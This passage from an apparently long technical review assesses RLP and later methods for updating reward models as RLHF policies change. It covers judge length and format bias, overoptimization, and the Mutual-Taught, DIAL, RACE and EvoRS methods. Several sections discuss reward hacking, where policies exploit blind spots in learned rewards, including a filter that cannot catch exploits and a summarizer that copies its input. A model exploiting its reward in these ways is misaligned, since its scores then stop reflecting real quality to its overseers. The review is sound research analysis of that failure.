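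The judges would have favored longer responses. In AlpacaFarm's preference data, the simulated annotators chose the longer response 64% of the time, about as often as people did. Always labeling the longer response as better would therefore have matched the simulated annotators' choices more often on those pairs than RLP-SPG's labels did on its own pairs. The two sets of pairs come from different policies, so this rule might do worse on RLP's samples, but no one has shown that clustering labels pairs more accurately than the rule does.

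Length alone is not enough to win. LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning wrote 950 characters on average, more than any other model that Dubois and colleagues measured, but won only 11% of its simulated comparisons. Among models that already answer sensibly, however, length can matter a great deal. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed and compared the results with its normal answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

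They proposed a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. It fits the judge's verdicts with

P(win) = σ(m + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + c · γ_x)

where m measures the model's advantage over the reference model, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x. The coefficients φ and c set the influence of length and difficulty. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It does not remove the effect completely: in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested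 length still moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%.

The correction appeared in April 2024, a month after the RLP paper, so Lang and colleagues could not have used it. Their win rates therefore reflect any preference for length as well as better content.

Newer judges do not all prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their study used ordinary answers instead of deliberately expanded ones, which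 may explain the disagreement.

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that current language-model judges score padded answers lower, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo scores them higher. Four of AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators used versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A win rate from 2023 or 2024 therefore partly reflects how now-obsolete models scored answers.

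Formatting could have a similar effect, since both RLP policies used bulleted lists in the clothes-drawer example. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred responses with lists 63% of the time, and people preferred them 69% of the time. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. Human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

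### What the experiments left unmeasured

RLP is supposed to work by making the reward model more accurate on the policy's outputs, but Lang and colleagues never measured that accuracy, before or after retraining. The label accuracies above are for the synthetic training pairs, not for the reward model trained on them. They could have tested the reward model directly by having the simulated annotators label 1,000 pairs of policy samples, for about $12. Without that test, we can only infer the mechanism from slightly higher win rates.

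The paper also does not plot true quality against KL divergence, the standard way to detect overoptimization. Win rates under PPO rise and then fall, so a single score depends on when training stopped, and Lang and colleagues do not say how they chose when to stop. A higher score could mean that the new reward model withstands more optimization, or only that one run stopped nearer its peak.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only LLaMA-7B, and suggest testing larger models and the newer LLaMA 2 next. They also suggest trying other ways to learn from preferences, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They left DPO out of their results table, although it had tied with PPO at 46.8% in Dubois and colleagues' simulated results. All the training and test data are in English, and they warn that the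 method may do worse in languages that were scarce in the model's pretraining data.

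## Has the method held up in later work?

Ackermann and colleagues rebuilt RLP-SPG in 2025 as a baseline for their own method, and it scored below PPO in three of four settings. The test didn't reproduce the original gain, but the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that RLP-SPG hurts performance either. Other researchers have kept RLP's aim of updating the reward as the policy changes, but they get their labels from other sources.

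### The independent test

Lang and colleagues give a folder in Alibaba's DAMO-ConvAI repository as the address for their code. Alibaba was still updating the repository on 26 May 2025, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But Ackermann and colleagues found no public implementation of RLP, so they wrote RLP-SPG from the paper's description. They left out RLP-UML because it had scored lower in the original experiments.

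Their version clusters ten responses per instruction, as the original does, but uses a larger entailment model and a threshold of four matching responses instead of five. Both changes slightly improved the results. They describe sampling the preferred response from the largest cluster and do not mention the original's rule of taking the one the old reward model scores highest. They also sampled responses to instructions that already had preference labels, whereas Lang and colleagues used 20,000 new instructions. If RLP-SPG helps partly by covering more instructions, this version loses that benefit.

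The policies summarized Reddit posts or answered short chatbot instructions. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs of responses for training and judged the finished policies against reference answers. OCRM, in the last column, is Ackermann and colleagues' own method.

| Task and policy | SFT | DPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
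| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 57.1 ± 9.7 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

All figures are win rates in percent. Only the first row comes from repeated runs, three for each method, and the ± figures are standard deviations. In that row, RLP-SPG trails PPO by 5.8 points, but the standard error of the difference is also about 5.8, so the gap could be due to chance. If the Qwen policies vary as much from run to run, their deficits of 7.7 and 5.3 points and the 2.3-point lead in the third row could also be due to chance.

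In Ackermann's runs, PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the difference between two single PPO runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.8. That is larger than the 3.4-point gain Lang and colleagues reported on AlpacaFarm, from what appears to be one run of each method. The comparison is rough, because Lang's LLaMA-7B may vary less between runs than Ackermann's 1-billion-parameter model, and each of Ackermann's runs used a different SFT model and new preference data.

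Several features of the test worked against RLP-SPG. The reward model began with nearly 28 times as many labeled pairs as in the original experiments, so synthetic pairs had less to add. The gold model's labels were also consistent, always favoring the response it scored higher, and Dubois and colleagues had found that consistent labels make overoptimization milder. In the chat task, Ackermann and colleagues limited responses to 106 tokens, which would have removed any part of the original gain that came from longer answers.

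In summarization, PPO trained on 300,000 sampled responses and RLP-SPG on 200,000. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because PPO had stopped improving after roughly 100,000. OCRM also reached 71.4% with the smaller Pythia model after 200,000 samples. The testers had an interest in their own method winning, although they did adjust RLP-SPG's settings in its favor. The judge was the same model that had supplied the training labels, so the win rates reflect that model's judgments, which may differ from what people prefer.

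One sample summary suggests that RLP-SPG may teach the policy to copy from the post. For a Reddit post asking whether a $500 video game is too much to give a boyfriend of six months, the RLP-SPG policy's summary repeats the title almost word for word, and the gold model scored it below PPO's. Independent samples are more likely to agree if they copy the same text, so a method that prefers the most common response could encourage copying. This is only one example, but anyone repeating the experiment could check whether the problem is general by measuring how much text the summaries copy.

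### Reweighting the human labels

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), generates no synthetic labels. It retrains the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. With π₁ as the SFT model and πᵢ as the current policy, a pair's weight is

w = [πᵢ(y_w|x) · πᵢ(y_l|x)] / [π₁(y_w|x) · π₁(y_l|x)]

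A pair gets a weight of 9 if the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write each response, and a weight of 1/4 if it is half as likely. Averaged over enough SFT pairs, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. The human judgments need no correction, because people's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

This answers the theoretical objection to a fixed reward model, but the exact weights are unusable for long text. If the current policy is 10% more likely to write each token of two 106-token responses, the pair's weight is 1.1²¹², or about 600 million, and a few such pairs would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the weights at 10 and then raise them to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into 1.002. A pair whose tokens are each 10% less likely gets a weight of 0.978.

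After this flattening, the two pairs differ in weight by less than 3%, so the reward model is trained on almost the same problem as before. In a single-run comparison after two rounds, stronger weighting (a power of 0.03 without the cap) gave a win rate of 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the standard setting and 64.4% for PPO. Full weights did restore the reward model's accuracy in the researchers' two-dimensional toy problem, where the weights are far less extreme.

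After each round, OCRM also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model, which lets the policy drift further. Much of OCRM's gain seems to come from this change. In another single-run test on summarization, it alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so the KL change accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Resetting the part of PPO that predicts future scores, another change in OCRM, gave only 60.0%.

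The remaining 4.2 points might come from the weights, from refitting the reward model, or from chance. Refitting the reward model with equal weights and keeping everything else the same would help separate these explanations, but Ackermann and colleagues did not run that control. They did try a weaker KL penalty for PPO, which helped but did not match OCRM.

The evidence that the method improves results is stronger than the evidence for why it does. OCRM beat PPO in all six combinations of task and model tested, including Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeler and judge, OCRM had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO. Three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 549 for PPO. RLP takes more compute because it trains a second policy from scratch. OCRM instead continues from each round's policy,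 which Wolf and colleagues found risky.

*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) tested a simpler method, which selects old pairs instead of weighting them. Krishna and Sahoo retrained the reward model on the 2,000 human-labeled pairs whose responses were most similar to the current policy's outputs. They tried four selection rules on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After one round, the resulting policies won 50% to 56% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs.

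After a second round, two of the four policies won 55% of the time against a policy trained with 75,000 random pairs. But the rule that had done best against the small random set, winning 59%, won only 41% against the large one. This inconsistent ranking suggests the results are quite noisy. Relevant pairs may be worth more than random ones, but this experiment is too small to show how much.

Both methods keep human judgments, which avoids the risk of false synthetic labels, but they provide little information about responses unlike any in the original data. If PPO training leads the policy to exploit the reward model in a new way that appears in no labeled pair, reweighting those pairs won't reveal the problem.

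### Labels from the order of training

Preference labels can also come from the training process itself. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that a policy improves when it trains. They pair a response from before a policy update with one from after it, and label the later response as preferred. The reward model learns from these pairs, then ranks responses for the next policy update, which uses DPO.

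The assumption fails if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, because the later response will contain more of the exploit. Shi and colleagues discard a pair when the old reward model scores the later response lower than the earlier one by at least one standard deviation of the earlier responses' scores. If that standard deviation is 1, they discard a pair with a difference of −1.5 but keep one with a difference of −0.4, even though it contradicts the old model.

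The filter rejects updates that score poorly under the old reward model, so it can't catch exploits, which by definition score well under that model. RLP-SPG has the same weakness. Unlike RLP-SPG, Mutual-Taught doesn't require samples to agree, so it draws on responses to every kind of instruction.

Shi and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model of the same size. They updated the policy twice, retraining the reward model in between, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more technical problems, the policy trained with the updated reward model scored 38.4% and the DPO policy scored 34.7%. The retrained reward model performed about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o on RewardBench, which tests whether evaluators identify the better of two responses.

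A lead of 6.9 points on 805 instructions is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but retraining the reward model can't explain all of it. Mutual-Taught already led by 4.8 points (38.4% to 33.6%) after its first policy update, when it was still using the original reward model. It selects the best checkpoint from each round, which may explain the early lead. After that update it gained another 15.7 points, compared with 13.6 for the fixed reward model over two further rounds. Retraining the reward model may therefore have helped, but by less than the full 6.9 points.

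### Adapting without any labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabeled responses similarly to RLP-UML. Its method, DIAL, uses labeled pairs from a source domain, such as English, and unlabeled responses from a target domain, such as Korean. DIAL trains one part of the network to tell the two domains apart and the rest to prevent this by representing them similarly. The usual preference loss on the labeled pairs keeps good and bad responses separate.

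Unlike RLP-UML, which pushes individual responses together, DIAL matches the two collections of responses as wholes, so a right answer and a wrong one can remain as different as before. Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound on the reward model's error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs.

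DIAL worked best when the two domains differed mainly in form. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when moving from English to three other languages. On Korean legal questions it reached 68%, compared with 69% for a reward model trained on Korean labels. Moving from short arguments to full student essays was harder: DIAL raised the correlation with human grades from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on graded essays gave 0.86.

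Wu and Choudhury did not test DIAL on the shift that policy training causes. That shift is especially difficult because matching whole domains is safest when both contain similar proportions of good and bad responses, and PPO is supposed to change those proportions. If the policy's responses are better on average than the SFT model's, a reward model that can't tell the two sets apart has lost some of the information it needs to score them. DIAL might still help with changes of style, but this would have to be tested on policy samples.

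### Rewards that change during training

By 2026, much research on open-ended tasks had moved from a single learned score to rubrics, written criteria that a language model uses to judge each response. Rubrics can also stop working as the policy changes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites RLP for one such failure, in which the reward doesn't cover the policy's new responses, but doesn't include it among the methods compared. Its bibliography also lists *EvoTrainer* (June 2026), which updates a policy together with its training setup and was co-written by a Yongbin Li, apparently RLP's third author.

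The recent method most similar to RLP-SPG is RACE, introduced in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its policy, a Qwen3-8B model, both answers prompts and writes the rubrics, and a smaller frozen model uses them to score the responses. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. If they differ in content but receive nearly equal scores, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. It then trains the policy to write rubrics that separate the two more clearly.

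The old rubric sets the order of each pair, and a new rubric that reverses that order receives a negative reward. RACE teaches the evaluator to be more confident in its own rankings, as RLP-SPG largely does. The old scores were nearly tied, so some of the rankings are probably wrong. Even so, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. Fixed rubrics from the same Qwen3-8B model averaged 70.1%, and EvoLM, which alternates between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule, averaged 71.3%. A conventional reward model scored lowest, at 63.5%.

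Chen and colleagues also measured the evaluator directly, which Lang and colleagues did not. On RewardBench 2, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2% and EvoLM's 46.0%, with the same small judge applying both. RACE's score fell to 47.9% when it was trained on randomly chosen prompts instead of those where the rubric had failed. Self-generated pairs can apparently improve an evaluator when the underlying model already contains much information about quality and training helps it write better criteria. A LLaMA-7B reward model contains less of that information and outputs only a number.

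In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators evolve together, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". This warning is part of a broader hypothesis about why models exploit rewards, but they also treat training the policy and evaluator together as one of three main remedies. The danger seems greatest when the policy's own behavior is the only source of new labels, as in RLP-SPG.

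Every five training steps, EvoRS has an outside language model agent examine recent responses and their scores, look for a fault in the reward, and propose several repairs. EvoRS tests each repair on the same recorded responses and adopts one only if it fixes the fault without spoiling scores that were already sound.

EvoRS raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's average score on a roleplay benchmark from 60.9 to 65.7, with a 27-billion-parameter model applying the criteria. Two methods with fixed rubrics scored 59.9 and 60.0, slightly below the policy's score before training. The differences were smaller in writing, where the policy scored 54.9 before training, 56.5 with the better fixed rubric and 57.0 with EvoRS.

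Li and colleagues then used the final version of the reward, unchanged, from the start of a new run, and the roleplay score was only 60.6. Even a reward refined over a whole training run did poorly when fixed, which is good evidence, at least in roleplay, for RLP's premise that a reward has to change with the policy. Removing checks on the proposed repairs also lowered the score, to 63.9 without the option of rejecting them all and to 62.5 without the comparison between them. RLP has no equivalent step and trains the final policy on the new reward model without first testing whether that model is better than the old one.
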